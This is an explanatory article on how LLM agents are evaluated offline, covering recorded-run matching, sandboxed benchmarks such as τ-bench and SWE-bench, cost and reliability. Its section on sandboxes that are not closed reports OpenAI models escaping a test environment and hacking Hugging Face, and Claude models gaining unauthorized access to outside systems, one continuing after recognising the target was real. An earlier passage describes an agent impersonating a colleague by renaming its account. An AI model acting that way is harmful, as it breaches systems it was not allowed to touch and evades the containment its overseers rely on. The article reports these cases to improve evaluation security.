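# Offline evaluation of LLM agents: how reliability, reuse and strengths are measured without live deployment

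## What is tested when an agent is tested, and what "offline" means

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts through software tools over many steps. For example, it might query a database, read the result, edit a record and write to a customer, continuing until the task appears finished. Companies use agents for support requests, programming and office work. Before deploying an agent, its developers want to know how often it will do the job properly. Offline evaluation means estimating this without letting the agent act on real users or live systems. The methods range from scoring an agent against stored records of earlier work to running it in a simulated airline with a simulated customer.

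### One flight change

An imaginary customer asks an airline to move her Friday flight to the morning and refund the difference in fare. She paid $320 by credit card. Her request resembles the airline tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The airline in the test has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a policy document that the agent has to follow.

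The model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness* (often called a "scaffold"), assembles the model's input from the customer's message, the airline's policy and a list of tools. When the model writes a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the history. The model and harness together make up the *agent*, so a test score measures the two together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) likewise describes a test of an agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together". The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, here the reservation database, the flight search, the payment system and the customer.

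One attempt at the task is a *run*, or rollout. In one good run, the agent looks up the reservation and finds an ordinary economy ticket. (The policy in τ-bench forbids changes to the cheapest fares, and the database software does not enforce every rule, so an agent that skips this step may well make a forbidden change.) It searches Friday morning and finds a direct flight for $250. It tells the customer the new departure time, the new price and the $70 refund to her card, and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes. The agent rewrites the reservation, issues the refund and confirms both. This sequence of actions and observations is the *trajectory*.

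Then a *grader*, which can be a rule, a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Yao and colleagues use a program that multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1. The first score is 1 if the final database matches the one that the correct changes would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts that the customer needed, in this case the figure 70. The database comparison is an *end-state check*, which inspects the environment after the run and not the steps the agent took. It also doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which is useful because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" when the payment system holds no refund.

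### The quantity a test estimates

A single run settles little, because the next one may go differently. What a developer wants is the expected score over runs,

J = E[R(τ)]

where τ is a trajectory, R is the grader's score for it, and E is the average over all the trajectories that can arise when this agent meets this environment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, spell out where those trajectories come from. The environment has a state that the agent cannot see in full. The agent's *policy*, π, assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far, and the environment then returns an observation, possibly with some randomness of its own. After the opening request, the probability of a whole trajectory is therefore a product with two kinds of factor:

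P(τ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, aₜ is the action and oₜ₊₁ is the observation that comes back. J therefore depends on more than the agent. Replacing the customer with a vaguer one changes J even though the agent stays the same.

If the grader gives only pass or fail, J is the *success rate*, estimated as c/n from c passes in n runs. A benchmark then averages these estimates over its tasks.

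Runs of the same agent on the same task differ for several reasons. One is sampling: a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. Developers can set the "temperature" to 0 so that the software always takes the likeliest token, but Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that runs still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to the servers. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and because computers round at every addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen, and one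 changed word early in a run can lead to a different search later.

The environment also causes results to vary. A flight search may time out, or a program may run out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-percentage-point gap between the tightest and most generous computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the model and harness held fixed. The user is another source of variation. In τ-bench, the database responds identically every time, but a language model plays the customer and words the requests differently in each run. Some of this variation is unwanted, but some is part of what the test should measure, because real customers also vary their wording.

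### Two meanings of "offline"

"Offline" has a strict sense and a broad one, and the imitation airline is offline only in the broad sense. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict sense, in which offline evaluation relies on static data prepared beforehand, and anything that reacts to the agent, including a simulation, counts as online. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same line between "static" and "dynamic" environments. Its static example is Mind2Web, where an agent predicts the next click on a recorded web page and the click has no effect. Its dynamic example is WebArena, a set of working websites in a closed-off setting.

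Developers tend to draw the line elsewhere. Anthropic's guide to agent tests groups all automated tests that run without real users, and distinguishes them from monitoring a deployed product and from A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. On this reading, a test is offline if no real person bears its consequences. This definition seems more useful, because the reasons for avoiding live tests don't depend on whether the substitute is static. Li and colleagues list cost, safety and privacy, and add that real situations do not repeat, so nobody can rerun a failure under the same conditions.

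*Offline evaluation* is any test in which the agent does not act on real users or live systems. The strict form is *recorded-run evaluation*, which scores an agent only against stored trajectories. For the flight change, the stored trajectory might be the conversation above, conducted by a human clerk or an earlier agent. The new agent receives the history up to the search results and proposes a next action, which the grader compares with the record. If the agent instead asks whether the customer would accept an evening flight, the record contains no reply to that question.

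A *sandbox* is an isolated, resettable copy of the environment. The agent runs its searches and changes reservations in the copy, and the tester restores the database afterwards. People can't be copied, so the customer is usually played by a *user simulator*, a language model with a written brief ("you want the morning flight, and you accept a refund only to your card"). Programmers can simulate tools and devices too. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer a mock phone with switches that only she can operate, so the agent has to talk her through a repair. Many tests combine these methods. τ-bench, for example, uses both a sandboxed database and a simulated user. A *live trial* is not offline, because it involves a real customer and real money.

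### Why single answers are easier to score

Mohammadi and colleagues compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to testing the car under various driving conditions. An agent's actions affect what it sees next. If it searches the wrong date, it gets the wrong list of flights, and everything it does afterwards starts from that list. A fixed set of questions, like a written exam, cannot reproduce this because its later questions don't change with the earlier answers.

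Errors also compound over the steps of a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) covers the simplest case, in which every step succeeds independently with the same probability p and the agent never repairs a mistake. A task of t steps then succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 98% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The success rate falls to s at a length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, that is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so this one-point gain in accuracy roughly doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time.

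Real agents break the formula's assumptions and can do worse or better than it predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the history, although models that reason before answering largely avoid this. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B passed 76% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 33% of tasks four times as long. It passed 22%. GPT-5.5 did better than predicted in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from long chains of software requests. It passed 94.9% of the segments when given them one at a time, so the formula predicts 35% for a chain of twenty, but it completed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the difference arose because the grader did not recheck every intermediate answer in a chain, and part is probably real competence. The formula is useful as a baseline for judging such results, but it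 predicts the performance of any particular agent poorly.

An agent can often complete a task correctly in more than one way. It may find a reservation by name or by booking number, and may quote the price before or after the departure time. A grader that requires one sequence will fail good runs. Checking only the end state avoids most of this, but the test's designers still have to decide in advance which end states are acceptable. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

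Side effects, however, are a reason to examine the path as well. An agent can move the flight correctly and issue the refund before the customer agrees, and the final database will still be correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates task completion, where the goal holds at the end, from policy-compliant completion, where every action along the way was also permitted. In one of its cases, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A grader that checked only for the code would have recorded an ordinary failure and missed the renamed account. Some side effects, such as payments, also cannot be undone by restoring the agent to an earlier state.

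The harness also affects the score. It controls how much of the history the model can read, which tools it can use and when the run stops. If the harness trims a long conversation and cuts the customer's "yes", the agent may ask her again or give up, and the model will look worse than it is. A different model may score highest with a different harness.

Finally, runs are expensive, especially on the long tasks that people most want to know about. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. Testers therefore set a budget, which cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure on one of these may only mean that the money ran out. Because results vary between runs, testers also have to pay to run each task several times.

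No test design deals with all of these difficulties at once, and people who build tests for agents disagree about which ones matter most. Some favor scoring agents against stored trajectories, which are cheap, repeatable and often come from real use. Others favor a sandbox because they think an agent shows its quality only when its actions have consequences, so they let it act on an isolated copy of the environment and then inspect the result. A third group cares less about where the run takes place than about repetition. An average success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails occasionally on every task from one that always fails on a few, so this group wants a separate measure of reliability, such as pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Those who trust live trials regard an offline score as a guess about real use until a trial with real users or real systems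 confirms it.

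## The case for scoring agents against recorded runs

Scoring an agent against recorded runs requires stored trajectories and roughly one model call per step. Recorded runs can also cover more applications than a controlled environment. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) explains that people can record a task anywhere, even on a company's working website, but somebody has to program a controlled environment. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, spans 833 apps. AndroidWorld, where the agent operates an emulated phone, spans 20, according to *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). On the web, Mind2Web has recordings from 137 real sites, while WebArena imitates four.

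The stored inputs also stay the same from one test to the next, even if the model's answers vary a little. Interactive tests are harder to keep constant. Yang and colleagues averaged four runs on a set of locally hosted websites because the results varied so much, even at temperature 0. They also left out one AndroidWorld task that would not start. Zeng and colleagues recorded 109 tasks on Chinese phone apps but kept only 86 for tests on working devices, partly because of login failures.

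Recorded tests can include steps that are too risky to try live, such as checkout, because a recording can't place an order. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested agents on both live websites and records. For the live tests, they chose only tasks without a login and watched the agents to stop them from buying anything. Tests on stored pages don't need these precautions.

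Matching an agent's steps against a recorded run also shows which step went wrong, whereas an end-state check shows only that the run failed. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares two web agents with human trajectories. The agent that chose each action as it went matched 82% of the human steps, and the one that planned every step in advance matched 58%. In one task, the comparison showed that the second agent's plan never set the travel mode to walking, which the task required.

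An organisation can do the same with its own logs. The airline could store steps from last month's correctly handled flight changes, run each new version of its agent on them, and inspect every step that the old version matched and the new one doesn't. This is a regression test, a check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. It uses the airline's own customers and rules, and it can detect small changes because one task supplies several data points. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, had 6,046 recorded Mind2Web steps to test on but only 174 WebArena tasks, so a single WebArena task moved the score by 0.6 percentage points. (Steps from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real advantage is smaller than those counts suggest.)

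### How step matching works

At each step of a Mind2Web task, the agent receives the goal, a stored copy of the page and the human demonstrator's earlier actions. It names an element on the page and an operation, such as clicking a button or typing a date. According to Zheng and colleagues, *element accuracy* records whether the agent chose a correct element, and *operation F1* measures the overlap in words between the agent's operation and the demonstrator's. A step succeeds if both the element and the operation are right. The test then moves to the next stored page, whatever the agent chose. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps that succeed, and a task counts as a match only if every step succeeds.

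AndroidControl works similarly, with screenshots. The action type, any typed text and the location of the tap must all match the record. To check the location, Yang and colleagues find the screen element nearest to the agent's tap and compare it with the demonstrated element. Other teams accept any tap within a fixed distance of the demonstrated point, which is too lenient for small buttons and too strict for large ones. Roughly 20% of AndroidControl's steps are labelled with the wrong action type or coordinates. Yang and colleagues filtered a sample of 500 steps and kept 398. On the unfiltered data, an agent that always acted correctly would still fail many of the mislabelled steps.

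AndroidControl can give the agent either the overall goal or an instruction for the current step. GPT-5, paired with a separate model that locates elements on the screen, matched 61.3% of recorded steps from the goal alone and 86.2% when told what each step should achieve. Part of that gap is poor planning, but the rest may be good planning that differs from the demonstrator's, and the score doesn't separate the two.

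Suppose that in the flight change, the recorded clerk looked up the reservation and then searched for morning flights, while the new agent would search first. The agent fails the first step. At the second step, its history already contains the clerk's lookup, so it proposes the search and passes. If it matches the clerk on every later step, it fails only one of about six steps, but the whole task counts as a failure even though the customer would have got her flight and refund.

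One mismatched step fails the whole task, so agents match a far smaller share of whole tasks than of steps. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, where the recorded tasks averaged five steps, the best agent matched 84.1% of steps and 47.4% of whole tasks.

### How much a matching score guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often an agent will succeed when it acts for itself:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

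J is the probability that the agent completes the task within H steps. M is the matching score, the average probability that the agent picks the demonstrated action in a recorded state. The quantity η is the average probability, over the same states, that it picks a different valid action. C measures how far the agent strays from the records. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and recorded states, of how often the agent reaches a state at that step to how often the state appears in the records.

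The theorem assumes that the demonstrated action is always valid, that a run fails only if the agent takes an invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a state missing from the records. An app that crashes by itself violates the second assumption. The third is hard to satisfy when η is above zero, since a valid alternative often leads to an unrecorded page.

The proof is short. If every failed run contains an invalid action, the probability of failure is at most the sum, over the H steps, of the probability of an invalid action at each step. At any one step, that probability is an average over the states the agent reaches. No state is more than C times as common there as in the records, so the average is at most C times the average over the records. On the records, the agent picks the demonstrated action with probability M and another valid one with probability η, which leaves 1 −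 M − η for invalid actions. Adding up H steps gives

1 − J ≤ H · C · (1 − M − η)

and rearranging gives the bound.

For a ten-step task with C = 1, M = 0.90 and η = 0.08, the probability of an invalid action is 0.02 at each step, and the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.80. Assuming independent steps and multiplying their probabilities gives nearly the same figure, 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. If η is 0, the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0, which is uninformative because no success rate can be below zero. The developer sees a score of 0.90 in both cases. η can't be calculated from the records because they contain only one accepted action per step, so somebody would have to judge the mismatched actions one by one to estimate it.

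Assuming C = 1 is also optimistic, because it requires the agent's states at every step to have the same distribution as the whole pool of records. Suppose each of the ten steps has its own screen and the agent passes through these screens in the recorded order. Each screen then makes up a tenth of the records but all of what the agent sees at its step, so C is 10 and the bound drops to −1. The proof still works if C instead compares the records with the agent's average over all ten steps, and for this agent that ratio is 1. Real agents stray from the recorded screens, however, which can raise C, and at C = 2 the guarantee in the example falls to 0.60.

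The bound is only a lower limit because it assumes that any invalid action ends in failure, while a real agent can often press "back" and try again. A more serious problem for recorded-run evaluation is that M can rise while J falls, even with no straying. Yang and colleagues give an example with one decision and two agents. The first agent picks the demonstrated action with probability 0.2, another valid action with probability 0.7 and an invalid one with probability 0.1. The second agent's probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent's matching score is twice as high, 0.4 against 0.2, but it succeeds only 50% of the time, while the first succeeds 90% of the time.

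### What happens when the agents can act

To see how often this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues compared AndroidControl scores with success on AndroidWorld for versions of their own models saved at different points in training. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line. It was 0.89 for versions trained with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and 0.63 for versions trained without it. The theorem makes this difference plausible, because C and η can change less in a model that stays close to one trained on the demonstrations. The 0.89 is somewhat reassuring for a developer comparing successive versions of one model. But all these versions are closely related, trained by the same team on data that include AndroidControl recordings.

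Step-matching scores track task completion less closely when the agents are unrelated. In the same paper, GPT-5-mini with a separate locating model matched 52.8% of AndroidControl steps, while GUI-Libra-3B, the team's smallest finished model, matched 57.3%. But on AndroidWorld, GPT-5-mini completed 40.9% of tasks and GUI-Libra-3B only 25.2%. A likely reason is that GUI-Libra-3B had learned what AndroidControl's demonstrators tend to do, while GPT-5-mini more often took another valid route or recovered from a mistake.

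Zheng and colleagues had found a similar reversal two years earlier. FLAN-T5-XL, a small model trained on web demonstrations, scored well above GPT-4 on step matching, but on live websites GPT-4 completed 13.3% of tasks and FLAN-T5-XL 8.9%. Those success rates are now out of date, though the reversal still appears with newer models. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), human graders passed OpenAI's Operator on 61% of live web tasks.

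Whole-task match errs more predictably, by underestimating how often an agent would succeed. An agent that matches every step of a recorded run would reproduce that run, and so succeed, if it acted for itself, at least where the software responds as it did before. Some agents that take other routes would also succeed, but they get no credit because, as Sager and colleagues point out, each recording shows only one way to carry out an instruction when there may be several.

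Zeng and colleagues measured both rates on the Chinese phone apps, and every agent did better when it could act:

| Agent | Whole-task match on recordings | Success when acting |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher interactive scores to the agents' freedom to go back and correct a wrong step. The three agents rank in the same order in both columns, which supports scoring against recordings. But the comparison is loose, because the interactive test had fewer tasks and GPT-4o decided whether each run had succeeded. All interactive tests of UItron also used a version with further reinforcement training, so some of the increase in the last two rows may come from that training. Only the first row compares the same model in both settings.

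Step accuracy can make an agent look much better than it is. The two base agents of Gan and colleagues matched the demonstrator on 41% to 50% of Mind2Web steps, depending on the test set, but completed only 12.5% and 13.6% of WebArena tasks. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but two features of the recorded Mind2Web test made it easier regardless of the tasks. They cropped each stored page so that the correct element was always visible, which spared the agent from scrolling to find it. After every mistake, the next step also began from the demonstrator's page.

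### Repairs, and where the method is sound

Defenders of recorded runs can answer much of this criticism by accepting several actions at each step. In the worked example, a complete list of valid actions would move the 0.08 from η into M, and the developer would see a score of 0.98. Gan and colleagues already do this in part by accepting more than one element where the Mind2Web records list several. But compiling complete lists takes expert work and doesn't change C. If the agent picks an accepted alternative, the record still continues from the demonstrator's choice, so the test can't measure whether the agent could have finished the task after its own choice. Estimating that from logs alone is a separate statistical problem called off-policy evaluation.

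Milestones relax the matching further by checking whether the agent reached certain intermediate points, regardless of how it got there. *WebSuite* (2024) used such checkpoints to grade an agent called SeeAct, running each task eight times. SeeAct never completed either of two longer tasks. It reached the first checkpoint in all eight runs of one task and in five runs of the other, but never reached the second checkpoint in either. These results locate the failure as well as step matching does, without penalising a different route. Milestones are a good way to score an agent's own trajectories, but the agent still has to generate them, as SeeAct did by acting on a website.

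A more modest defence is that recorded runs can serve as a regression test, even if they can't predict success. Two versions of an agent are scored on the same records, so the errors in their scores largely cancel in the comparison, provided that C and η hardly differ between the versions. That assumption is reasonable after a small change to the instructions or the harness, but risky after a change of model. Even small changes can give mixed signals. Gan and colleagues added a small module to their web agent that picked the action itself whenever it was confident enough. With a loose confidence threshold, the smaller of their two agents lost 1.0 to 1.9 points on four recorded test sets from GUIAct, another collection of web tasks, but improved on all three Mind2Web sets. In interactive tests, it rose from 12.5% to 13.8% on WebArena, or about two tasks, and slipped from 53.3% to 52.5% on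 the simpler tasks of MiniWoB++. A team that rejected every version that lost a point or more on GUIAct would have rejected this one, and the interactive results don't settle whether that would have been a mistake. It makes more sense for somebody to look at the step where a new mismatch appears than to reject the version automatically.

Scores from recorded runs are most reliable when a task has one step and one right answer. With H = 1 and η = 0, the bound becomes J ≥ 1 − C(1 − M), so a matching score of 0.98 on representative records guarantees a success rate of at least 98%. Examples of such tasks include finding a named button on a screen and copying a booking number from a customer's message into a search.

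Recorded runs also work well for checking that an agent avoids a forbidden action. The airline can collect stored conversations that stop just before the customer has agreed to the new flight, give them to the agent and count how often it issues the refund anyway. The grader only has to check for the refund, so it doesn't matter that many different replies would be acceptable. The count applies only to conversations like the stored ones, so the airline would have to add new recordings once its agent starts leading customers into conversations that its clerks never had.

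## The case for running agents in a sandbox and checking the result

In a sandbox, an agent can have conversations that an airline's clerks never had. If it asks whether an evening flight would do, a simulated customer answers, and the agent's booking is recorded in a copy of the airline's database. Supporters of this kind of test argue that an agent's job is to bring about a result, so any sequence of steps that leads to the right reservation and refund should count as a success, even if the agent picks the wrong seat and then corrects it.

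Checking the result of a sandbox run also avoids the two unknowns in the bound for recorded runs. The grader gives full credit to valid alternatives and repaired mistakes, so nobody has to estimate η. The agent is tested in the states its own actions produce, so C doesn't matter either. The pass rate estimates J directly, but only for the simulated airline and as judged by this grader.

### Building a test from a repaired bug

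The best-known tests of this kind come from old software bugs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected problem reports from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, together with the changes the developers made in response. In one task, the login code in Django, a toolkit for building websites, queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The developers fixed this with a two-line check.

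To turn this into a test, the tester first needs a container image, a stored snapshot of a file system with the right version of Python and every package that Django requires. A program such as Docker can use one image to start any number of containers, each isolated from the others. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three layers of images: a base that all tasks share, about 60 Python environments, and an image for each task.

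Each task starts from the project's code just before the developers' fix. Epoch AI explains that every task needs its own sandbox because every fix was made to a different version of the code. The UK AI Security Institute's *SWE-bench Verified* package disables internet access by default, which is sensible because the real fix is public.

The agent then receives the text of the problem report as its instruction. The reports average 195 words and the projects average about 3,000 files, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. The agent typically has a command line and a file editor, which it can use to read the code, run it and write its own tests. The tester also caps the steps, time or money the agent may use.

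When the agent stops, the grader applies its *patch*, the list of changed lines, to a clean copy of the code and runs tests that the agent has never seen. At least one of them fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The others, a median of 51 per task, passed before and are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The patch need not resemble the developers', so the agent can put its check for a missing username anywhere. Afterwards the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the same image, which undoes everything the agent did.

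Before accepting a task, Jimenez and colleagues ran this procedure on the developers' own fix. They dropped the task if the software wouldn't install or no test went from failing to passing. Together with earlier filters, this cut about 90,000 code changes to 2,294 tasks.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. It couldn't explore the code. A search program chose some files, and Claude 2 wrote a patch in a single attempt. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). The two scores come from different task sets and different ways of working. They should also be treated with some caution, because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports tests that reject correct patches and models that had seen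 some of the fixes in training. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are also broken. Agents have clearly become much better at repairing software, but a difference of a few points between top scores on either benchmark means little.

### A conversation with one right outcome

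τ-bench needs much less machinery. Its airline consists of data files and 13 Python functions, six of which can change the data, so resetting it only means reloading the files. The difficult part is writing the customer's brief.

In one task from the benchmark's online shop, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. The simulated customer is therefore instructed to prefer whichever saves her more money and to want to hear both amounts. The only correct change to the database is to return the bottle and refund her credit card. The agent's messages must also include the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can look up the products in any order and word its messages as it likes.

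If the brief didn't settle the choice, the simulated customer might decide differently from one run to the next, and a correct agent would sometimes end with the "wrong" database. Yao and colleagues found such gaps by trial. They wrote a brief, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, removed whatever was ambiguous and tried again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. This is slow, but once it is done, a program can grade every later run in an instant. (GPT-4o, among the best models of 2024, passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Those scores are now history.)

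Neither benchmark prescribes the steps an agent takes, but they check the end state differently. SWE-bench accepts any final code that passes its tests, so a patch can pass while breaking something the tests don't cover. τ-bench compares the entire final database with a single correct version, so one unwanted change to another customer's order fails the run. Its tasks therefore have to be unusually definite. Real customers often say that any morning flight will do, and the designers have to narrow such a request before an exact comparison can work.

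AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks across nine imitation apps, combines the two approaches. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a grader that tests the final state of the apps to check whether the agent completed the task and whether it made changes it shouldn't have. An airline could do the same for the flight change by accepting any Friday-morning seat, provided the refund matches the fare and all other reservations are untouched. The test writers have to anticipate unwanted changes, though, unless the tests forbid every change outside a short list of allowed ones.

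### Twenty thousand runs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example of sandbox testing across many agents. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per run. Three of the benchmarks involve the web, three involve scientific work, two involve programming, and the ninth is the airline part of τ-bench.

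HAL's software can run any agent whose code has a function that takes a task and returns an answer. It starts hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers rented from a cloud provider) and gives each one a task and suitable processors. It limits how many tasks run at once, collects the results and shuts the machines down. It also keeps the agent's software separate from the benchmark's, because the two often need conflicting versions of the same package, and logs every model call and its cost. Tests that would take weeks if run one after another finish in hours, but the recorded times may not reflect normal use because so many simultaneous runs can hit the model providers' rate limits.

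Even this setup couldn't hold the model constant. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind a name without notice, so two tests of an agent, months apart, may have used different models.

Their most surprising result concerns reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may generate to think before it acts. They compared a lower setting with a higher one in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21. In their abstract, they say that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Even if all 21 were declines, a fair coin tossed 36 times gives at least 21 heads about one time in five. The result is better read as a failure to find a reliable benefit from higher effort. It also concerns models from 2025, and the "high" setting allowed the Claude models only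 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

Spending more on the model often didn't buy higher accuracy either. The most expensive option was on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agents that no cheaper agent or mixture of agents can match in accuracy, for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven. It cost $0.10 per million input tokens, against $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. But a very cheap agent can be on the frontier with a low score because nothing else costs so little, so a developer who needs high accuracy should look at the more expensive end of the frontier.

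The harness made a large difference to cost. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one using the same model, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing the results of scientific papers) and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

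### The price of a working copy

The average run cost $1.84, but costs varied widely by benchmark. Testing one agent cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Sandboxes can also need a lot of storage. Keeping every SWE-bench image ready for reuse takes about 2,000 gigabytes, according to SWE-bench's documentation, although the default setting needs only about 100.

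The larger burden is building a copy that works. Before HAL, connecting one benchmark to a common harness could take a week, and the result can still break. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacle did not always cause the failure, but some of those zeros probably result from faults in the test rather than the agent.

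Automation is making sandboxes cheaper to build, at least for software. *SWE-Factory* (2025) used agents running on GPT-4.1-mini to build environments for 671 reported problems in four programming languages. It produced 269 valid tasks at an average of $0.045 each. Software is easier to automate because open-source projects come with tests and a public history of fixes. An airline building a sandbox for its refund desk has neither, so its staff would have to write the rules, the data and the correct outcomes themselves.

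### What stays outside the copy

A copied website doesn't change unless somebody edits it. Testers can send agents to real websites instead, as HAL does with Online Mind2Web, but then two agents tested a month apart may face different pages, for example because a site has redesigned its checkout page or added a consent pop-up.

Sandboxes also mostly leave out other people. In τ-bench's airline, the database changes only when the agent changes it. The last morning seat will still be there after ten messages, whereas in a real airline another customer may have bought it. An agent that searches once and books much later is therefore not penalized for the delay. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that existing environments are poorly suited to situations with several agents. τ-bench does simulate one customer, but we need separate evidence of how closely it behaves like a real one.

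These tests also don't cover long stretches of time. SWE-bench grades a patch as soon as it is finished, so a clumsy fix that makes later changes harder scores the same as a clean one. A τ-bench run ends with the conversation, before the customer could find a mistake on her card statement. A tester could in principle simulate the following months, but would have to invent more of the events the longer the simulation ran.

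As with recorded runs, the errors from these gaps may largely cancel out when we compare two similar agents, but not when we predict how many real customers will get what they asked for, so a high sandbox score can be far too optimistic. Li and colleagues note that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less on whether it resembles the real one.

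### When the sandbox isn't closed

The method's safety depends on isolation, and in July 2026 two companies disclosed that their isolation had failed. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that during an evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

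Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of them, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open, so the models didn't need to break out. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models at first thought the real systems were part of the exercise. One of the three models involved stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognized this and continued.

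All six runs came from tests of hacking skill, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. A customer-service agent in a simulated airline is much less likely to cause this kind of harm. But the incidents expose a general weakness of end-state checks. A grader that inspects only the sandbox can't detect what an agent did outside it. Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing the logs, months after the earliest run, and the two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

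Anthropic now recommends that testers hold these environments to the same security standard as any other system in which its models run. It believes that checking every route to the internet before its own runs and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Cutting off the internet completely is easy for the flight change, because the agent needs only the copied database and the simulated customer. It is much harder for an agent that researches questions on the web, because the sandbox then has to contain a convincing imitation of part of the web.

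## The case for measuring reliability apart from success rate

Suppose an airline tests two agents on the same ten tasks, and both have a success rate of 80%. The *patchy* agent solves eight of the tasks every time and never solves the other two, which involve group bookings and pets. The *erratic* agent solves each of the ten tasks in 80% of its runs. The airline could use the patchy agent as it is by sending requests involving group bookings or pets to a clerk. No such rule would help with the erratic agent, because every request has a one in five chance of failing.

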